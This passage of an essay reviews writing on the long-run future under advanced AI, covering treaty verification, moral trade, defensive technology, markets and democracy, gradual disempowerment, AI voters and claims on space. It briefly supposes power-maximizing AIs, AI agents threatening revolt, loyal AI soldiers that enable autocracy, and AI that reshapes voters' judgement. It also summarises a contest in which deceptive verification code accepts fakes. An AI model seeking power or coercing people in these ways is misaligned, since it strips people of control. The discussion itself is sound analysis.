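where q is the chance of detection and G is what the cheat would gain. If cheating is worth $30 billion and the chance of detection is 60%, the deposit has to be more than $50 billion. This could work well when the stakes are limited. If cheating might win permanent control of the world, no country would own enough to make a sufficient deposit. Somebody also has to hold the money. Automated cryptographic services can already do this without a bank, though at present they mostly serve criminals, such as hackers who demand ransoms.

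Detection is difficult when the relevant facts are military secrets. The United States, for example, might struggle to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack without revealing information that makes them easier to attack. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually help. The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays about keeping power widely spread as AI replaces human labour, suggests using AI auditors to verify arms-control treaties. An auditor could examine private records without passing them on, in a way that both sides could check. Each side would still need to know that the records were complete, because a proof about a list of warheads can't reveal a warhead left off the list.

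Rivals could also jointly design "treaty bots" that would act on their own against anyone who broke an agreement. Assadi cites this suggestion from Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*. The bots would be a limited version of the AI institutions described earlier, without worldwide dominance. But each side would need to be sure the other had not sabotaged the design.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest showed how hard it could be to verify an agreement. The contest asks people to write programs that look harmless to expert judges but contain malicious code. That year it worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on an imaginary disarmament treaty. Inspectors would use a detector to compare each object with a known warhead, and it would display only "yes" or "no" to protect design secrets. Contestants had to write software for the detector that would pass its tests but accept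 fakes. The winning program altered how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

This trick might not have worked in a programming language designed for proving mathematically what a program does. But Lennart Heim, whom Assadi cites, notes that one side could still exploit a misunderstanding about what the shared program was meant to do.

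Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid all of this by showing one another their code and rewriting themselves so they cannot break a promise. Assadi is not convinced, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard for them to read and edit as our brains are for us. He also thinks it is much too early to be confident that technology will help honesty more than deception.

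### Compromise between moral views

Besides stopping races, reliable agreements could enable trade between groups that disagree about what is good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers such trades. Bob might agree to recycle, which matters a lot to Annie, if she stops littering, which matters a lot to him. On a much larger scale, people with ordinary moral views could turn the Milky Way into their idea of utopia while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, settled all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. For example, one that values only bliss and another that mainly values wisdom might create a society of people who have plenty of both.

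MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if very few possible futures are close to ideal, some compromise of this kind is the most likely way to reach one. They are much less hopeful about compromise between groups that can never have enough and each want to fill the universe with one exact kind of thing. If two such groups each own half the universe, each gets half of what it wants without trade, and trade can hardly improve on that.

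Growing wealth could make compromise easier or harder. Assadi cites an argument that rich people gain less from each extra dollar, so they have less reason to risk a fight for more. But Forethought warns that once people have satisfied their ordinary wants, their remaining desires may have no limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival. If both are right, people should bargain early, while a modest share of the future would still satisfy many of them.

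Bargaining also invites threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. Even a few threats could do great damage if people carried them out. Suppose 95% of resources go to good lives and 5% to carrying out threats, and each unit of harm cancels 20 units of good. The total is 95 − 100 = −5, so the future is worse than nothing. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they own to those who make them. A legal system could ban threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether everyone would accept such a system or whether it would last.

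Compromise can fail in other ways. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the best moral views. A majority could ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly. And people cannot trade over the future if competition has already determined it. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments in the essay, but that still means losing most of the possible value.

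### Newcomers and cartels

An agreement can work well for its members at the expense of everyone else. At Alanya, people could join the lottery only if they knew the names and positions of the sites, which they learned by working on someone's boat. When there were more boats than sites, some had to wait their turn. A treaty among today's great powers could shut newcomers out entirely. Freezing every country's military AI at its current level would stop a race, but it would also prevent weaker countries from ever catching up. An equal limit would be fairer, though the leading countries would have less reason to sign.

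The methods members use to catch cheats would also help a cartel. Firms that fix prices have to watch one another for secret discounts, and powers that had divided up space could use their inspectors to keep new settlers away. Digital minds created after the powers signed would have had no say in the terms.

Frequent renewal is one protection against this. The Alanya fishers drew up new lists every year, so they could adjust when the fishery went from 34 sites and 37 boats in 1983 to 37 sites and 40 boats two years later. They could safely let the agreement lapse between seasons because nobody could use the gap to take over the whole fishery. But if a treaty on advanced weapons had a known expiry date, each member would have a reason to prepare secretly for the race that might follow.

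Members would also need a way to deal with power-maximizers outside the treaty. They could contain these outsiders by force, which would move the members partway towards a world government, or they could rely on strong defences.

### Defences strong enough to ignore rivals

If a group can protect itself easily, it doesn't matter whether its rivals keep their promises. Until farmers had ships that could reach the Andaman Islands, the foragers there didn't have to make a treaty or match the farmers' numbers. The Sentinelese still hunt and gather on one of the islands, and they now remain isolated partly because the Indian government forbids outsiders to land.

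Military security would not be enough, because a society that keeps out every invader can still lose its young people to richer neighbours or its customers to cheaper producers. Distance protected the islanders from these pressures as well. A group that depended on trade would have a reason to become more like its competitors even if its borders were safe.

Some people expect space to favour defenders, because attackers would have to send everything they needed across light years, while whoever arrived first could protect a star system with a small part of its resources. Cosmic expansion will eventually protect groups of galaxies from one another, though competition could continue inside each group.

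Attackers might instead have the advantage. The most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets because they could not dodge. Weapons that set off a chain reaction, such as one that made a star explode, would also help attackers. Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will ultimately favour attackers or defenders.

If defenders do have the advantage, the important contest is the race to claim territory first. Suppose a star system is worth 100 units of resources to its owner, and whoever claims it first can hold it forever. If two equally fast groups race for it, each has an even chance of winning and could reasonably put up to 50 units into the race. Between them, they might use up everything the system was worth. If the winner could easily lose the system later, claiming it first would be worth less and neither group would put as much into the race. Strong defences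 can therefore make the race more wasteful, unless the groups agree in advance who gets which systems.

### Competing first and choosing later

Shulman proposed in 2012 that people with uncompetitive values could use a later defensive advantage, and Christiano developed the idea the following year. A group would compete as hard as its rivals until nobody could threaten it, then pursue what it valued. For example, lovers of music might give it up while they gathered stars as fast as any power-maximizer, then fill those stars with music. The delay could be relatively short. If the competition lasted ten million years and the safe period ten billion, the wait would be only 0.1% as long as the safe period.

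The plan fails if the group no longer wants music by the time it is safe. Suppose the group has a 0.1% chance in each generation of abandoning the plan for good. The chance that it still has the plan is about 37% after 1,000 generations and less than 1% after 5,000. The plan therefore suits a short race, or minds that can reliably preserve their goals. Hanson's settlers, who change a little at every star, would probably forget why they had set out. Assadi adds that people might have to give up consumption now for benefits in the very distant future, and isn't sure they would be willing to.

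### Defensive technology instead of central control

On Earth, people can try to create a defensive advantage deliberately. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. He wants developers to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in control of them. The Intelligence Curse endorses the approach and argues that it would help preserve freedom. After a disaster caused by AI or an engineered pandemic, governments would face pressure to centralise power, perhaps with something like Bostrom's freedom tags. If better defences prevented the disaster, governments would have less reason to do so.

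The essays list many possible defences. Companies that make DNA to order could screen every request for dangerous sequences, and cities could test their sewage for spreading pathogens. Ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems could kill germs in the air. AI could rewrite old, insecure software and help prove mathematically that new programs do what they should. None of these would stop every attack, but several layers together could stop nearly all. If four layers each blocked 90% of attacks independently, only one in 10,000 would get through. In practice more would, because a clever attacker would look for a method that got past all four.

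This approach still needs governments. The essays call for compulsory checks on DNA companies' customers and a ban on creating pathogens that could cause pandemics. A country that refused these rules could endanger all the others, so the rules would work best under an international agreement. The essays also recommend AI tools that keep people economically useful, so that power stays widely spread, but say this can't last indefinitely.

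Defensive technology would help mainly by weakening the case for a world government. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, defences that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% would make such a government not worth creating. Defensive technology would do less to prevent value erosion directly, since a town with clean air and secure computers could still lose its livelihood to a town that had given up everything except work.

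### Safe borders for cruel societies

If a successful attack takes 50 times as many resources as defending against it, a society that tortures its members is safe from any neighbour less than 50 times as strong. The neighbours could take in refugees, but the society's rulers might not let anyone leave, and a digital mind cannot escape from a computer that somebody else controls.

The neighbours could instead offer to pay the rulers to stop the cruelty. This would be a moral trade, and it would cost little if the cruelty mattered little to the rulers. But other societies might then create victims of their own to collect the same payment. The neighbours could prevent this by agreeing never to pay, but that would not help the existing victims.

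A treaty could set minimum standards before any society had secure borders, and require every society to admit inspectors. To enforce it, someone would have to keep enough power to break through any society's defences. A power-maximizer that gained control of that force could use it against the kind societies too.

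## Markets and democracy carried into the far future

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that market economies under democratic government can already deal with value erosion and lock-in better than any replacement could. Unlike a treaty, a fortress or a world government, their proposal relies on institutions that already exist. They extend this claim to a future with superhuman AI, explosive growth and settlements across much of the reachable universe. They use "democracy" to mean elections together with structural limits such as the separation of powers. They imagine a federation in which some planets mostly govern themselves and rules get weaker as they cover more territory.

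They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy, identify what each one assumes, and ask whether AI, space settlement or very fast growth would make that assumption false. They think most of the arguments still hold and several get stronger.

Goldstein and Salib compare pessimists about the long-run future to Karl Marx. Marx saw real dangers in industrialization, such as falling wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted a crisis, but he did not foresee how liberal societies would respond, with new kinds of work and the welfare state. Goldstein and Salib think pessimists make the same mistake when they extend a bad trend without asking what voters and firms would do about it. The comparison is weaker for AI because it could make workers unnecessary, whereas factory owners and armies in Marx's time needed them.

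### What prices reveal

Anyone who plans an economy has to collect information and then combine it. AI could make combining it much easier. But the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the information is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words. A commuter may not know what a shorter journey is worth to her until she compares two flats at different rents. On a stronger version of Hayek's view, there is no fact to collect until she chooses. Goldstein and Salib conclude that AI planners would still need markets to get this information.

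An AI that could predict the commuter's choice would weaken this argument, since a planner could use the prediction whether or not there was a fact about the choice beforehand. For that case, Goldstein and Salib rely on an economic theorem that competitive markets, if nothing else goes wrong with them, reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so even a perfect planner could not make everyone better off.

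This is a low standard, because an economy in which one person owns nearly everything and billions are poor can meet it. A second theorem shows that a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth first and then letting people trade. The argument for markets therefore depends on a government willing to redistribute, as Goldstein and Salib accept.

### Bargaining over side effects

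Markets go wrong when a sale harms people who have no part in it. The economist Ronald Coase showed that the victims could solve this by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a factory gains 100 from a dirty process that costs its neighbours 150. If the factory has a right to pollute, both sides gain if the neighbours pay it between 100 and 150 to stop. The deal creates a total gain of 50, so it will not happen if lawyers and meetings cost 60, but it would if AI negotiators could arrange it for 5.

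Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make it much cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and commit to contracts. That would help end wasteful races that nobody wants, which continue because the racers have failed to agree to stop. It would not help anyone who cannot take part in the bargaining, such as people not yet born. Goldstein and Salib hope that very long lives would give selfish people a reason to look after the distant future. They admit that such people would mostly invest in things they could keep for themselves, although new technology would benefit everybody.

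They also dispute the claim that trade can do little for two groups that each own half the universe and want to fill it with different things. One group might be better at propulsion and the other at turning matter into computers. Suppose each owns 50 units of resources but, working alone, could use only 40 before cosmic expansion put the rest out of reach. If sharing their methods raises this to 45, both gain without agreeing about anything else. This works between groups that want to use resources for something, but it doesn't change what they use them for.

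### Why elected leaders serve the public

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain public spending by the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader has 1,000 units to spend, and spending them on clean water would be worth 2 units to each resident. A dictator who needs 100 supporters would bribe them instead, because each would get 10 units. An elected leader who needs 10,000 could pay each only 0.1, so clean water is the better way to keep their votes. The leader's best choice changes at 500 supporters, where a bribe is also worth 2 units to each.

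Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this should change in the far future. But their argument assumes that leaders need people's support. In a podcast about the paper, they discussed how loyal AI bureaucrats and soldiers could remove that need and make autocracy more competitive.

Elections also make promises believable. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the poor can threaten the rich with revolution only at certain moments. Suppose the rich receive 100 a year. A revolt would permanently destroy 40 of that and give the poor a 50% chance of taking the remaining 60, so it is worth an average of 30 a year to them. Both sides would do better if the rich paid the poor 35 a year instead. But the poor expect the payments to stop once they can no longer threaten a revolt, and a single payment of 35 is worth much less than an average of 30 every year. Giving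 the poor the vote solves this, because they can then vote to continue the payments.

If AI made revolution impossible, the rich would have no reason to offer anything. Goldstein and Salib reply that ordinary citizens might get access to much more powerful weapons, which would give leaders more to fear. They add that poor AI agents might threaten to revolt unless they got a share. Neither possibility is very comforting. Bostrom considers constant surveillance because of the danger from cheap weapons of mass destruction, and a government that bought off rebellious AI agents might still ignore humans.

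### Removing bad rulers

Goldstein and Salib expect error correction to gain more strength than any other argument for democracy. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best.

An example shows how much this can achieve. Suppose that 60% of candidates would govern well. At each election, voters remove a bad ruler 70% of the time and mistakenly remove a good one 20% of the time. In the long run they will have good rulers

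(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 84%

of the time. If nobody could ever remove a ruler, the chance of having a good one would be 60%. If voters could not tell good rulers from bad ones and removed half of each, it would still be 60%.

Correcting bad policies becomes more valuable in the far future because people will know less about which policies work, and a ruler who never dies could keep a bad policy going for much longer. Goldstein and Salib concede that another well-known argument for democracy, that large groups of voters can be more accurate than individuals, gets weaker if technology makes individuals very accurate.

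Elections protect people best against mistakes that voters can still recognise. They protect less well against value erosion, or against a singleton that has altered its voters' judgement, because in both cases voters may no longer recognise the mistake.

### The argument over gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the future without a coup or an AI rebellion. Like Dafoe, they think economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, wages make up around 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over this work, firms and states will have less reason to care what people want, and those that keep humans involved will lose to those that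 don't.

Goldstein and Salib reply that voters do not want to starve and will demand redistribution. If the government gives people a large share of what AI produces, they will remain the economy's main customers, and firms will keep making what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it does not need their money. Goldstein and Salib answer that the comparison rests on the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who applied his analysis only to income from abroad that few citizens help to earn. If citizens owned the AI systems, they could refuse to pay tax or shut production down, much as workers can strike. If one company owned all the AI, voters could easily seize its wealth or regulate it heavily. Norway's government still answers to its people even though the country has a great deal of oil.

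The argument about citizens' power conflicts with the one about the company. If a government can easily take AI systems from a powerful company, it can also take them from ordinary citizens who threaten to shut them down. Striking workers have power because the government cannot do their work without them, but it could run confiscated machines itself. Norway also has human police and soldiers, and its democracy is older than its oil industry.

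Goldstein and Salib could still say that elections would stop a government from doing this. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated that reply and warn that redistribution only moves the burden from the economy to the state, because people who live on government payments depend on the government more than it depends on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence voters and lawmakers. Goldstein and Salib give good reasons to think that democracies would redistribute, but explain less well why governments that no longer need their citizens would remain democratic.

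David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that countries which let people participate meaningfully would probably be at a competitive disadvantage. He expects many people without jobs to become full-time activists, because campaigning for a larger payment would be their only way to get richer. He compared them to baby birds competing for food, but acknowledged that they could all gain if they persuaded the government to increase the total.

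Goldstein and Salib also question whether human work will lose its value. Suppose an AI can do research worth $1,000 in an hour or cook 20 meals, while a person can cook one. Each hour of human cooking frees three minutes of the AI's time for research, so that hour is worth up to $50. On this reasoning, more capable AI means higher wages. But if anyone can run another AI for $10 an hour, nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents an hour to cook. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages would fall if AI ran out of more valuable work, or if AI and people needed the same scarce resources to survive. Carlsmith thinks it is clear that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive, whatever happens before then.

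### Whether good futures need good values

Goldstein and Salib doubt that the people in power need good values. Markets can promote welfare even when the agents in them don't care about it, as when selfish bakers sell bread to the hungry. The future might therefore go about as well as possible even if its values were locked in, as long as its inhabitants traded efficiently under a good democratic government. In his talk, Carlsmith starts from the opposite assumption, that in the long run good things happen only if agents who care about them have a reasonable amount of power, although he admits this is not obvious.

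The disagreement depends largely on what welfare means. In the economic theorems, it means satisfied preferences. Suppose that competition replaces minds that love music with minds that want only to work, and that every worker gets plenty of work. The market may now satisfy more preferences, so by this measure nothing has gone wrong. Someone who values music or pleasure for its own sake would say that the future has lost most of its worth. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that lock-in might be more worrying on theories that value goods such as pleasure, art or friendship directly, because an efficient market might not provide them.

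This is a large concession, since people who fear value erosion want to save those goods above all. Even someone who cares only about preferences might object, because the music-lovers presumably wanted music to continue after they died. A theory of welfare can count that wish, even though market prices don't reflect it.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that liberal societies improve people's values. People who want to avoid unwelcome moral truths can withdraw from society, but they will win no followers that way. If they try to spread their views, they risk hearing a better argument and changing their minds. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this favours moral progress only if true ideas spread better than merely catchy ones. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could quickly find ideologies that spread extremely well and harm the people who adopt them.

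Carlsmith's assumption is therefore safer for anyone unsure what welfare is. If nobody with money or votes wants something good, it will survive only by luck.

### Minds that multiply to win elections

One vote per person works because people are expensive to raise and parents cannot reliably choose their children's politics. Neither is true of AI. If a country had 100 million human voters and one million AI voters, and the AI population doubled every month, AI voters would outnumber humans within seven months. Whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters and win every election.

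Goldstein and Salib suggest several safeguards, and think many of them would have to go into a constitution, where an ordinary majority could not change them. The table lists what each might make permanent.

| Safeguard | How it would help | What it might lock in |
|---|---|---|
| No vote for AIs that serve a particular person | Owners cannot multiply their own votes | Officials decide which AIs have views of their own |
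| A cap on AIs' total share of the vote | Humans keep their influence however many AIs exist | A tiny minority could rule over almost everyone |
| Limits on AI reproduction | No group can suddenly swamp the others | Groups keep roughly their present sizes |
| Random variation in new AIs' politics | Nobody can manufacture loyal voters | Founders choose the range of views |
| Basic liberal values built into new AIs | Newcomers will support free elections | One generation's idea of liberalism |

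The rule about built-in values is a form of value lock-in, while the others are closer to locking in who holds power. They might still be worth having, since without them the richest maker of minds could impose its values on everyone. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that a liberal who cares about the long run can accept some restrictions on people living now to protect the freedom of later generations. Limits on copying voters would fit that principle, but a permanent cap could deny freedom to most of the minds that will ever live.

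Goldstein and Salib expect everybody to prefer such rules if a race to make voters would be expensive, uncertain and destructive. A group that felt sure of winning would not prefer them. They also say that the right choice depends on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally, which nobody yet knows. It would be sensible to make the rules temporary while people find out, but wrongly giving AIs the vote would be much harder to undo than wrongly withholding it, because once AIs are a majority, humans cannot take the vote back without their consent.

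### Rivals that want only growth

A power-maximizer could follow the rules of a market, work hard, spend nothing on pleasure and reinvest whatever it earned. Goldstein and Salib propose giving AIs with their own goals legal rights and duties, so that they would have something to lose by breaking the law. This might discourage theft, but a power-maximizer could come to own most of the economy without stealing anything.

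Goldstein and Salib regard inequality as a fairly boring problem with a known solution, which is to tax the rich and transfer the money. A wealth tax could stop a power-maximizer's share from growing. But like Bostrom's tax on pure workers, it would have to apply everywhere, and voters would have to keep supporting it even though the power-maximizer could spend its whole fortune on politics.

Domestic taxes do not restrain foreign rivals. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy start with economies of equal size, and every dollar of investment adds 50 cents to yearly output. If the democracy invests 20% of its output and spends the rest on its people, it grows by 10% a year. If the autocracy invests 30%, it grows by 15%, and after 30 years its economy is about 3.8 times as large as the democracy's. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the states whose people have the least power could end up with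 the strongest economies. They consider limits on AI mostly a stopgap unless countries coordinate.

The standard arguments for democracy mainly show that people live better under it than under the alternatives, not that democracies outcompete rival systems. If free societies lose the economic advantage they have had, they will need strong defences or enforceable treaties to survive, and *Liberalism Forever* says little about how to get either.

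### First claims on space

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill worries that the rule for space will be "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to grab resources keeps them indefinitely. The sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured much of it could outgrow every rival without fighting a war.

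Goldstein and Salib are much less worried about early advantages. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither man's company dominates the world today. If owners hold out for too high a price, inventors look for substitutes. Governments can also break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib think it usually works best to divide resources into medium-sized pieces with clear property rights, even if the first to arrive gets them. Equal shares for everyone would be so small and scattered that a single owner could block a large project.

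The comparison with Standard Oil depends on the government being stronger than the company. A firm with a billion times the Earth's supply of sunlight could ignore a court order. Inventors can replace oil with another fuel, but it is hard to imagine a replacement for energy itself. In their podcast, Goldstein and Salib doubted that anyone could monopolize solar power, since others could always build more collectors. That answer is good while there is room around the sun, but gets weaker as the best places fill up.

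They also suggest auctioning property in space. It would then go to the highest bidder instead of whoever gets there first, and the proceeds could be shared with everyone. But someone would have to stop launches until the sale, so the proposal needs the kind of delay that they criticize in the long reflection.

### Proposals for buying time

MacAskill would try to arrange such a delay now, while few people care about the subject. New laws and treaties could include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or ownership of anything there. Other limits could take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He warns that his suggestions are preliminary and that many may be misguided.

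Goldstein and Salib count many of them as liberal. He wants several companies to supply military AI, so that no single company can give a leader a private army, and he wants citizens to have access to the best AI advisers. He would also replace the common system of voting for one candidate, perhaps with approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like.

MacAskill is much less confident than Goldstein and Salib that power will stay divided. He describes how AGI could turn an ordinary company or national project into something like a world government. The project's board decides whom a superintelligent AI will obey. If that AI soon does 99% of the world's work, the board controls almost everything, including whether to hand power back. He would therefore prefer that a group of countries build superintelligence together, or that a single country build it and spread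 control widely within its borders. Allies that make essential chipmaking equipment, such as the Netherlands and Japan, could use their role as suppliers to bargain for a share of control.

He also hopes the leading countries can agree to slow down. He points out that a guaranteed 80% of a vast fortune is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. This is true for anyone who values each additional dollar less than the last. A power-maximizer that valued every unit of power equally would be indifferent between the two, and would race if its chance of winning were slightly higher.

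MacAskill's best answer to lock-in is to make important laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite network, began with interim agreements. Its members started to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms were temporary. For a society of very fast minds, MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years.

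Expiry dates would suit the rules on AI rights and space, where people know least about what is right. However, MacAskill notes that groups might spend enormous resources competing for influence before each renewal. Letting a law expire also would not bring back spacecraft that have already left.

He would also train AI to have good values, so that it could give leaders honest moral advice. This puts him closer to Carlsmith than to Goldstein and Salib. He would like AI systems to be uncertain about morality and to want to do whatever is actually right, but he expects companies to prefer predictable products that avoid controversy.

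MacAskill raises one argument that counts against dividing power at all. Suppose that the future depends on five separate issues, and that its value is the product of how well people handle each, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every score is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale and different people decide each issue independently, the expected value is

(1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3%

If a single ruler decides all five and handles them equally well or badly, the expected value is 1/6, or about 17%. The ruler would do better even if every score were a quarter lower.

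MacAskill finds this intriguing but urges great caution because centralized power has a terrible record. The model also allows no outcome worse than zero, so a sadistic ruler in the model does no more harm than an incompetent one. Its five decision-makers never talk to one another, vote or learn from a neighbour's success.
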